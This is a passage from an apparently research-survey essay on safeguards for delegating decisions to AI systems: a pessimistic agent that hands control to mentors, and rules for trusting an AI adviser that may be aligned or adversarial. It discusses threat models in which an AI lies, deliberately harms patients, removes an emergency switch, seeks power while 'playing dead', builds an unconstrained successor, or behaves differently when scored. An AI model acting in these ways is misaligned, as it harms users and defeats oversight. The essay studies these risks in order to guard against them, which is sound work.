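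Suppose *L* is 999 and the agent earns 0.9 per step. A new plan would earn 1 per step if it worked and −999 per step forever if it failed. If the chance of failure is *p*, the plan is worth 1 − 1,000*p* per step, so the agent accepts it only if *p* is below 1 in 10,000. If the agent believed the worst possible reward was 0, it would accept any chance of failure below 10 per cent.

At each step *t*, the algorithm works as follows:

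1. If a mentor is partway through a turn, the mentor acts.
2. Otherwise, the agent works out the highest value it can expect, which is an average of future rewards that gives more weight to earlier ones. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
3. Whatever the value, with probability t^(−1/3) the agent picks a mentor at random, who then acts for a longer turn.
4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

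With *L* = 999, step 2 transfers control whenever even the best plan has a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to −999 forever. Step 3 lets the agent learn how well the mentors' strategies work. These random turns become rarer, but also longer. If the agent discounts each later step by a further 1 per cent, the schedule is roughly as follows, leaving out the safety overrides in step 2:

| Step | Chance of starting a random turn | Length of turn | Share of steps taken by mentors |
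|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

Mentoring would take nearly all of a human's time during the first million steps. Ebtekar and Cohen also allow trusted AI policies as mentors.

### Doing as well as the best mentor

The first theorem limits regret against the best mentor to order T^(2/3+ε) over *T* steps, for any ε above zero. On all but a shrinking share of steps, the agent's prospects are at least about as good as any mentor's. This is possible because the random turns give the agent accurate predictions of what would happen if it followed each mentor.

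Like ordinary regret, this measure does not count losses the agent can no longer avoid, so protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

The constants are also very large, because they grow with the square of *L*. Suppose there is one mentor, *L* is 999, and the shortest program for the true environment is 100 bits long, which is far too short for a realistic world. For about the first 2 × 10²⁵ steps, the bound on the agent's average shortfall is then no lower than the largest possible shortfall. A separate bound limits the expected number of safety overrides to about 7 million, however long the agent runs.

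Those overrides may be spread over a very long time. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that simple events keep happening for the first time, and that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A mentor may therefore need to stay available long after the agent seems to have finished learning.

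### No simple event without a precedent

In the safety theorem, an event *E* is anything that a program can recognise from the history of actions, observations and rewards, including the action just taken. Its complexity, K(E), is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. For a constant *C* that doesn't depend on the event,

**if L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C), the agent's reward-maximising policy never triggers *E* before a mentor has.**

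The proof uses environments that behave normally until *E* happens and then give a reward of −L forever. The mixture contains one for every such event. Until *E* happens, that environment's predictions match those of the normal environment, so no amount of earlier experience is evidence against it. Suppose these environments hold 1/512 of the total weight and *L* is 1,023. Once *E* happens, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − 1,024/512 = −1, so a mentor takes over. The agent takes this into account when choosing an action. Whenever it acts for itself, its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses one that would trigger *E*.

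In online imitation, hypotheses that copied the true one until a critical moment were a serious danger. Here the agent's safety depends on them.

This part of the result is a worst-case guarantee. It holds for every history, including one produced by an adversary. Only the limits on regret and on the number of overrides require the true environment to be in the mixture. If it isn't, the agent might perform badly or call on mentors forever, but it still won't be the first to cause a sufficiently simple event. The theorem also doesn't assume that the reward measures what people want.

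Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give the example of an action that would probably send an email to the White House. A program could check for a version of this event by searching each action for the text "@whitehouse.gov". The theorem covers that event, but storing the text alone takes 120 bits in the usual encoding, so a program that included it in that form would require *L* to be more than 10³⁶. With the same discounting and 100-bit environment as before, the bound would then allow about 10⁴⁰ safety overrides. An agent that deferred so often would be safe mainly because it rarely acted.

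For any realistic *L*, the theorem doesn't cover the event "the agent has done something that a particular person would call a catastrophe". A program to recognise this event might have to simulate that person's judgment, and *L* would then have to exceed 2 to the power of 10¹⁴, based on Christiano's guess about the length of a full description of a human. No value of *L* is enough for an event that no program can recognise, such as "the agent has started a computation that will never end".

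The theorem may still rule out a complex harm if the harm requires a simple first step. An elaborate fraud might require the agent's first bank transfer, which the agent would leave to a mentor. But a transfer that a mentor makes for an honest reason counts as a precedent for the agent's own. A larger *L* helps a little: if *L* is 1,024 times the required size, the event must happen 37 times under mentors' control before the agent's own policy can cause it.

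### What changed from the 2020 agent

The proposal simplifies one from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), in which Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that considers just enough of its most probable world-models to make up, say, 95 per cent of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. To decide when to defer, it samples a world-model and a model of its single mentor according to their probabilities, and checks whether the mentor would do much better.

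Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually matches its mentor, but not how quickly. Their safety bound depends on the complexity of the true environment. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−100), and an event's complexity contributes another factor of 2^(−20). To keep the chance of causing the event below 1 per cent, the models the agent ignores must have a combined weight below 10⁻³⁸. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period of mentor-chosen actions would greatly increase the true environment's weight. The 2026 theorem avoids the problem because the required *L* depends only on the event.

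The older paper also shows that a pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. For example, if a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives a reward of ½, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

This example exposes a gap in the safety guarantee. Let the event be that an observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin. This would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent it is certain to happen eventually. The safety theorem still holds, because it allows a mentor's action to trigger the event. A sufficiently pessimistic agent can supply nearly all the evidence, and then a fair toss by the mentor completes it. A guarantee about who takes the last step may therefore offer little protection against harm that builds up gradually. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge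 a related problem with their own agent, which is that each mentor inherits a situation that other policies have shaped. They call for study of whether mentors can reliably avoid bad events in these conditions.

Pessimism does have an advantage over another common safeguard, which penalises an agent for departing from a model that imitates trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that a Bayesian imitator can't rule out simple behaviour in a new situation, even if those people would never behave that way. A reward-maximising agent can wait for something unprecedented to happen and then exploit this uncertainty with little penalty. The same uncertainty gives the Golden Handcuffs agent a reason to stop and return control to its mentor.

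### Building an approximate version

Nobody can run the ideal agent, because no program can compute its mixture exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the 2020 paper shows how to restrict the mixture to protect against events that a program can recognise quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They hope that neural networks, which some researchers think approximate this kind of prediction, will make a practical version possible.

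They also cite evidence that developers can train networks to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to earn high scores from a reward model. A penalty that kept the language model close to its original behavior helped a lot when the reward model was ordinary, but made results worse when it was pessimistic. This is encouraging, but pessimism about scores for written answers is much narrower than pessimism about every kind of new event.

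*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines what happens when a learned model replaces the ideal mixture. Training doesn't constrain the model's predictions in situations that never arise in the training data, which is where the agent needs to be pessimistic. It only weakly constrains them in rare situations. If the model's average excess error is 0.001 bits per episode, its error in a situation that occurs once in 100,000 episodes could be as high as 100 bits. A planner makes this worse by seeking out actions about which the model is too optimistic.

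Suwandi shows how to set a more cautious threshold so that the approximate agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. This requires a known limit on the model's error. Suwandi also proves, with a counterexample, that perfect agreement about when to defer doesn't ensure that the agent avoids the event. Approximation can also change which actions the agent prefers when it acts for itself.

### Caution, bad mentors and successors

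The agent can't distinguish beneficial new events from harmful ones. If a cure for a disease would be a simple event that no mentor could bring about, the guarantee that prevents a new catastrophe also prevents the cure. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that these mentors are safe. They say experiments will be needed to determine whether any value of *L* gives an acceptable balance between safety and performance.

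A mentor has to know a safe action when the agent hands over control, but doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe. This is easier than the job of a supervisor who must spot and block dangerous plans. It is still difficult if the agent has brought the mentor into a situation that only the agent understands.

The agent plans as if no mentor will ever take over, so it has no direct incentive to prevent an override. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this with proposals for an agent that plans as if no one will ever press its shutdown button. Such an agent might learn that people expect the button to work, and seek power so that they can't take advantage of it while it is "playing dead". Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because its own forecasts trigger the override, and a mentor can then redirect it or shut it down.

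Finally, they do not solve the problem that the agent might build a successor without its constraints. The safety theorem would rule out the agent doing this before a mentor had, if a short program could recognise the act. But mentors have probably launched programs many times, and a successor might look like any other program. A mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

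## Delegating a single decision without feedback

The agents and users described so far face long series of decisions, and much of their protection comes from learning along the way. But some choices arise only once. A city might have to accept or reject an AI system's plan for relocating its hospitals, and by the time anyone knows whether the plan was good, nobody will face the same choice again. With no later rounds to average over, regret bounds protect the user no better than tossing a coin between the predictors.

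The user can do better by limiting the damage in advance or by relying on a belief about how likely the adviser is to be honest.

### Using a prediction without trusting it

In the ski rental problem, a skier can rent equipment for 1 unit a day or buy it for *b* units, without knowing how long the season will last. With hindsight, the skier would buy on the first day if the season lasted at least *b* days and rent throughout if it were shorter. Without a prediction, the safest fixed plan is to rent until day *b* and then buy, which never costs more than twice the optimum. If *b* = 100 and the season lasts at least 100 days, the skier pays 99 + 100 = 199 units instead of 100.

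Now suppose an AI system predicts whether the season will last at least *b* days. In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (2018), Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar proposed a rule with a setting λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust:

- If the prediction is a long season, buy on day λ*b*.
- If the prediction is a short season, buy on day *b*/λ.

The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the prediction is right and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum if it is wrong. Computer scientists call performance under a correct prediction "consistency" and performance under any prediction "robustness". With *b* = 100 and λ = 0.5, the bounds are 1.5 and 3:

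| Prediction | Actual season | Skier's cost | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| Long | 50 days | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Short | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Short | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

More trust in the prediction improves the bound that holds when the prediction is correct and worsens the bound that holds however wrong it is. At λ = 0.1, these bounds are 1.1 and 11 times the optimum. A skier who trusted the prediction completely would never buy skis after a forecast of a short season, and would pay ten times the optimum if the season lasted 1,000 days.

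The rule does not specify λ, but a skier can choose it by estimating how likely the prediction is to be right. If that chance is 80 per cent, the weighted average of the two bounds is lowest at λ = 0.5, where it is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. If the chance is 50 per cent or less, the best setting is λ = 1, at which the skier ignores the prediction.

This guarantee doesn't require a track record, and it holds even if the predictor lies on purpose. But it depends on the skier being able to rent cheaply each day and see each morning whether the season has ended. A city that must accept or reject a plan today can't put off the decision in this way.

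### An AI that may be aligned or adversarial

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) look for safeguards that work when a user has to delegate all at once. In their model, the user must decide which patients to treat. The user gains 1 unit for each treated patient who benefits, loses 1 for each who doesn't, and gains nothing for patients left untreated. The user knows the success rate in each group of patients, such as an age band, but not which individuals would benefit. An AI system can predict who would benefit from treatment by using further data. The system is either aligned, and maximizes the user's payoff, or misaligned, and minimizes it, but the user can't tell which.

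The user has two controls. The first is a treatment rate, which is the share of each group that the AI must treat. The AI chooses the individuals, and the user can enforce the rate by counting, without understanding the AI's choices. The second is to give the AI only data that keep each patient's estimated chance of success within a chosen range.

Consider a group of 100 patients in which the treatment would help 90. Treating everyone gains 90 − 10 = 80 units, or 0.8 per patient. Suppose the user instead lets the AI choose which 90 to treat, with no limit on its data:

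- An aligned AI picks the 90 who would benefit, for a payoff of 0.9 per patient.
- A misaligned AI treats all 10 patients whom the treatment would harm and 80 of the others, for a payoff of 0.7.

Delegating therefore raises the best-case payoff by 0.1 and lowers the worst-case payoff by 0.1. Fudenberg and Liang describe such choices with a frontier, the set of best-case and worst-case payoff pairs where neither payoff can rise without the other falling. They prove that with unrestricted data the frontier is a straight line along which each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit, whatever the groups' success rates. Changing the treatment rate moves the user along this line but doesn't improve this one-for-one tradeoff. If the user puts weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best, delegating is worthwhile only if η is below one half.

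Without a fixed treatment rate, a misaligned AI could treat only the 10 patients who would be harmed, and the worst-case payoff would fall from 0.7 to −0.1. Asking the AI for probabilities and treating everyone above 50 per cent is no better, because a misaligned AI could influence how many patients are treated as well as which ones.

The one-for-one exchange also depends on benefits and harms being the same size. Suppose a failed treatment does 9 units of harm instead of 1. In the group with a 90 per cent success rate, treating everyone then gains nothing on average. Letting the AI choose 90 of every 100 patients to treat gains 0.9 per patient if it is aligned and loses 0.1 if it isn't. In a group with a 10 per cent success rate, where the user would otherwise treat no one, letting the AI choose 10 of every 100 gains 0.1 per patient if it is aligned and loses 0.9 if it isn't. Severe harms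 therefore strengthen the case for letting an AI veto treatments that the user would otherwise give, and weaken the case for letting it start treatments that the user would otherwise withhold.

### Controlling what the AI can find out

Limiting the AI's data can make delegation better for the user. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, scaled up to 900 patients, 400 would benefit from treatment, and the user puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. With unrestricted data, an AI that chooses 400 patients to treat could gain 400 units or lose 400. The weighted value is −100, so the user would do better to treat no one.

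Suppose the user instead supplies data that the AI can't use to single out any set of patients with a success rate below one third, and lets the AI choose 150. In the best case, the data identify 150 patients who are certain to benefit, and an aligned AI gains 150 units. In the worst case, a misaligned AI treats 150 patients with a one-in-three chance of success, which helps 50 and harms 100, for a loss of 50. The weighted value is now +25, and the possible gain is three times the possible loss.

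The best limits are asymmetric:

- In a group where the treatment usually fails, the user would otherwise treat no one, so the AI is useful for finding the exceptions who would benefit. The data may identify certain successes, but the user may need to keep them from identifying certain failures, because a misaligned AI would treat those patients.
- In a group where the treatment usually works, the AI is useful for finding patients to leave out. The data may identify certain failures, but the user may need to keep them from identifying certain successes, because a misaligned AI would leave those patients untreated.

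Fudenberg and Liang also prove a cutoff result. If *d* is the distance between a group's success rate and one half, the user should rely on the AI for that group only if η is below 1/(1 + 2*d*). For the three age groups in their example, this gives:

| Age group | Success rate | Distance from one half | Rely on the AI if η is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
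| Over 75 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

As a user becomes more cautious, they should stop relying on the AI for the oldest group first and the youngest last. The limits on data give more protection when the share of a group that would benefit is near one half. If only 10 per cent of a group would benefit, no limit can guarantee a success rate above 10 per cent among the patients the AI treats.

Better limits help little when a group's success rate is far from one half. If the rate is 90 per cent and the user weights both cases equally, the best limit stops the data from showing a chance of success above about 95 per cent. This raises the weighted payoff per patient only from 0.8 to 0.803.

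The input limits are the most fragile part of the proposal because they reflect what the user believes the data can reveal. A more capable system may find patterns in the same records that the user didn't know about, which would make the worst case worse than the user calculated. Treatment rates don't have this weakness, but they require a batch of similar cases. The patients count as one decision because nobody learns anything between them, but there are enough of them to set a rate. A city deciding whether to approve a single plan can't use an approval rate to constrain the AI.

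### Advice that is truthful with a known probability

A user deciding a single case might rely on an estimate of the adviser's honesty. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an adviser who reports honestly with a known probability α and otherwise sends whatever message would do the most harm. The user looks for the rule that gives the highest average payoff against such an adviser.

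If there are only two possible actions and the user has no information of their own, the best rule is almost always to follow the adviser completely or ignore it completely. Suppose the user would act in every case. Let *G* be the average gain from the cases where acting helps and *L* the average loss from the cases where it harms. The user should follow the adviser only if

α > max(*G*, *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

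Suppose an adviser knows whether the treatment would work for one patient from the group with a 90 per cent success rate. Then *G* = 0.9 and *L* = 0.1, so the user should follow the adviser only if it is more than 90 per cent likely to be honest. On average, following an honest adviser yields 0.9, treating without advice yields 0.8, and following a dishonest adviser yields −0.1, because it would recommend treatment only when the treatment was harmful.

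If we read Fudenberg and Liang's weight η as the chance that the AI is misaligned, the required probability falls to 50 per cent with 100 such patients and a fixed treatment rate. Fixing the rate lets us defer to an AI we trust much less, but only when there are enough cases to apply it.

The threshold is never below one half, and it can be much higher for irreversible decisions. Suppose an action gains 1 unit in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses a million units in the other. Then *G* is about 1 and *L* is 1,000, so the user should act on the adviser's word only if the adviser is at least 99.9 per cent likely to be honest.

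When the user has more than two options, or evidence of their own, they can partly trust the predictor. Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule then amounts to choosing a "trust region". The user accepts a report inside the region as is and replaces a report outside it with a point on the region's edge.

They illustrate this with a doctor who must decide whether to order further tests after an AI system has read an X-ray. The doctor also has evidence from an interview, and the two mistakes are equally costly. Before seeing any evidence, the doctor considers illness and health equally likely, and the AI's honest reports would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Their formula gives these regions:

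| Probability that the AI is honest | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the AI is 75 per cent likely to be honest and reports a 95 per cent chance of illness, the doctor should treat that figure as 64 per cent. The doctor then orders the tests unless the chance of illness based on the interview alone is below 36 per cent. A doctor who trusted the AI completely would order them unless that chance was below 5 per cent.

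The figure of 64 per cent comes from averaging over the two kinds of adviser. Among 1,000 patients, an honest AI would give reports above 64 per cent for about 270, whose average chance of illness is 82 per cent. A dishonest AI would give such reports for about 125 patients who are probably healthy, whose average chance of illness is 25 per cent. The average chance across all 395 patients is 64 per cent. Moderate reports are safe to believe because a dishonest AI does more harm with extreme ones.

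If missing an illness is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the region shifts upward, so the doctor should believe alarming reports more readily and reassuring ones less readily. The doctor should also not tell the AI what the interview revealed, since a dishonest AI could use that information.

On questions with more than two possible answers, an adviser can be useful even if it is probably dishonest. Suppose exactly one of ten drugs would cure a patient, each is equally likely, and the adviser knows which it is. If the adviser is 20 per cent likely to be honest, the drug it names works at least 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice. A dishonest adviser has nine wrong drugs to choose from and can't make all of them look as likely as the right one. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with *N* possible answers, the threshold probability of honesty can be as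 low as 1/*N*.

These results give the best possible protection against a dishonest adviser when α is known, but the user has to estimate α separately. A good record in tests is weak evidence about α, because in the earlier experiments models behaved differently when they believed someone was scoring them.

### Preferring the adviser's judgment to one's own

Bayesian philosophers ask what a user would have to believe about an adviser for delegation to be rational. They do not assume that a misaligned adviser does its worst.

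In Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), *Deference Done Better*, deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of one's own. The user must decide whether to delegate before learning what the expert thinks. Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on the user's beliefs that they call total trust. For every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

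E_user[*X* | E_expert[*X*] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*.

If the user learned that the expert's estimate of some quantity was at least *t*, the user's estimate would also be at least *t*.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible states of the world, *a* and *b*, which the user considers equally likely. The user believes that an AI with the same aims assigns a probability of 0.8 to *a* if *a* is true and 0.9 to *b* if *b* is true. The choice is between a bet that pays 1 in state *a* and loses 1 in state *b*, and a bet that does the reverse. The user expects to gain nothing from either bet when deciding alone. The AI would choose the winning bet in both states, so the user expects to gain 1 by delegating.

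The user doesn't know which state is true or what the AI currently thinks, but has enough reason to delegate if they believe the AI gives a high probability to whichever state is true. If the AI instead gave the true state a probability of only 0.2, it would choose the losing bet every time, and the user should not delegate.

The second AI also shows why delegation requires total trust. Let *X* be the payoff of the bet on *a*. When the AI estimates *X* at 0.6, the true state is *b* and the bet loses 1, so the condition fails. If the AI must choose between this bet and a certain payment of 0.59, it takes the payment in state *a* and the losing bet in state *b*. The average payoff is −0.205, when the user could have had 0.59 for certain. Whenever total trust fails, the same construction produces a decision that the user shouldn't delegate.

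Total trust doesn't require the user to adopt the expert's opinion. In the two-state example, a user who learned that the AI assigned probability 0.8 to *a* would become certain of *a*. The LessWrong post *local trust* gives an example where the user ends up less confident than the expert. The user initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. They would raise this to 75 per cent if they learned that a forecaster, Alice, put the chance at 75 per cent or more, but only to 70 per cent if they learned that she put it at exactly 75 per cent.

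Delegating a decision can be better than deciding alone but worse than deciding with advice. Suppose a bet wins 28 units if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't, so it breaks even at a 72 per cent chance of rain. You would refuse it on your own. Alice would accept it whenever her forecast was 75 per cent or more, and you would expect to gain 3 units on average when she did, so you should prefer to let her decide. But you would do better still to hear her forecast first, because you would refuse the bet when she said exactly 75 per cent.

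The condition is also a low standard because it compares the adviser only with the user. A forecaster that strategically hides part of what it knows, but stays calibrated, can satisfy total trust on the question it forecasts. Its probabilities are still at least as good a basis for decisions as the overall average.

### Delegating every problem or only some

The conditions for delegation become much stricter when an AI system may have its own aims as well as its own beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues consider a user who is uncertain about both. They ask when the user should be willing to delegate every problem in a rich set of decisions, which they call universal delegation. They prove that this requires the AI to share any preference between actions that the user would have after learning the AI's beliefs and aims. The requirement must hold for every combination of beliefs and aims that the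 user thinks the AI might have.

A single exception is enough to break this condition. Suppose a company is 99.9 per cent sure that its AI system is aligned, and has to decide whether to keep an emergency switch. If the AI is aligned, the switch makes no difference. If it is misaligned, removing the switch would be disastrous, and the AI would remove it. The company should make this decision itself, because it does at least as well that way and might do much better. The proof similarly shows that if the user and the AI would disagree in some possible state of affairs, there is a decision that matters only in that state, and delegating it makes the user worse off.

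Universal delegation therefore requires near-perfect alignment, or at least near certainty of it. Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximize expected utility and that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and aims. They expect the problem to be harder with real AI systems, whose aims and reasoning are less clear.

Delegating particular problems requires much less. Suppose a user who gives rain a 50 per cent chance will face only a bet on rain. The user believes the AI will forecast a 60 per cent chance of rain if it is going to rain and 40 per cent if it isn't. These forecasts are far too cautious, and the AI would refuse some bets that the user would take after learning its forecast. Even so, delegating is at least as good as deciding alone, whatever the price of the bet.

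Delegating a particular problem helps the user if the AI's information adds more value than its different aims remove. In another example from the paper, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 units with equal probability, and the user can open it or leave it. Deciding alone, the user opens it and expects 2 units. An expert learns one value that the box doesn't contain. If the expert shared the user's aims, it would leave the box closed only when the remaining values were −5 and 3, and the user would expect 2.33 units. But this expert's payoff from opening the box is either 4 units higher than the user's or 3 units lower, with equal probability. The expert opens the box too often in the first case and too rarely in the second, so the user expects only 1.92 units. The information adds 0.33 units, but the misalignment removes 0.42, so the user should decide alone.

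An AI may also have options that the user lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. Suppose a user can accept or decline each of three gambles, whose average payoffs are 2, 0 and −1.67. Accepting only the good ones gives an average of 0.67 across the three. An AI with the same beliefs and aims can also reach two better gambles, worth 2.5 and 5, which raises the average to 1.9 across all five. The user would gain by delegating even if the AI kept 1 unit per gamble for itself. But greater reach can also expose the user to much worse options, including traps that the user could never have entered alone.

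### What the user has to know

Each approach replaces the missing track record with some other knowledge:

| Approach | What the user must know | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ski rental rule | The costs of waiting and of committing | Any prediction, honest or not |
| Treatment rates and input limits | Each group's success rate and how much the data can reveal | Any choices the AI makes within the limits |
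| Trust region | How likely the adviser is to be honest and how well informed it is | Any behavior by a dishonest adviser, on average |
| Total trust | What each possible opinion of the adviser would imply about the world | The user's own expectations |

The ski rental rule requires the least from the user, but few important decisions let the user wait with so little loss. Fudenberg and Liang's controls depend on facts about patients and data, which a hospital could study before it used the AI. With these controls, the user can calculate the best and worst cases without judging the AI's motives, but the decision still depends on how the weight η balances the two.

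Total trust depends only on the user's beliefs. The condition holds or fails based on how the user reacts to Alice's forecasts, not on whether she is actually calibrated, as discussed in *local trust*. A user could totally trust a skilled liar and lose everything while meeting every condition of the theorem. The theorem establishes only whether delegating is consistent with the user's beliefs, which a persuasive AI system could influence.

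Experience could correct such mistakes if the decision came up often. The extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann et al., 2025) models a user who repeatedly chooses whether to delegate and observes the payoff. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm converged on the better choice. But the paper adds that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and recommends calculating the value of delegation in advance for one-off or high-impact decisions. That calculation needs estimates of the AI's aims, accuracy and reach, and a single decision provides no chance to check them first.
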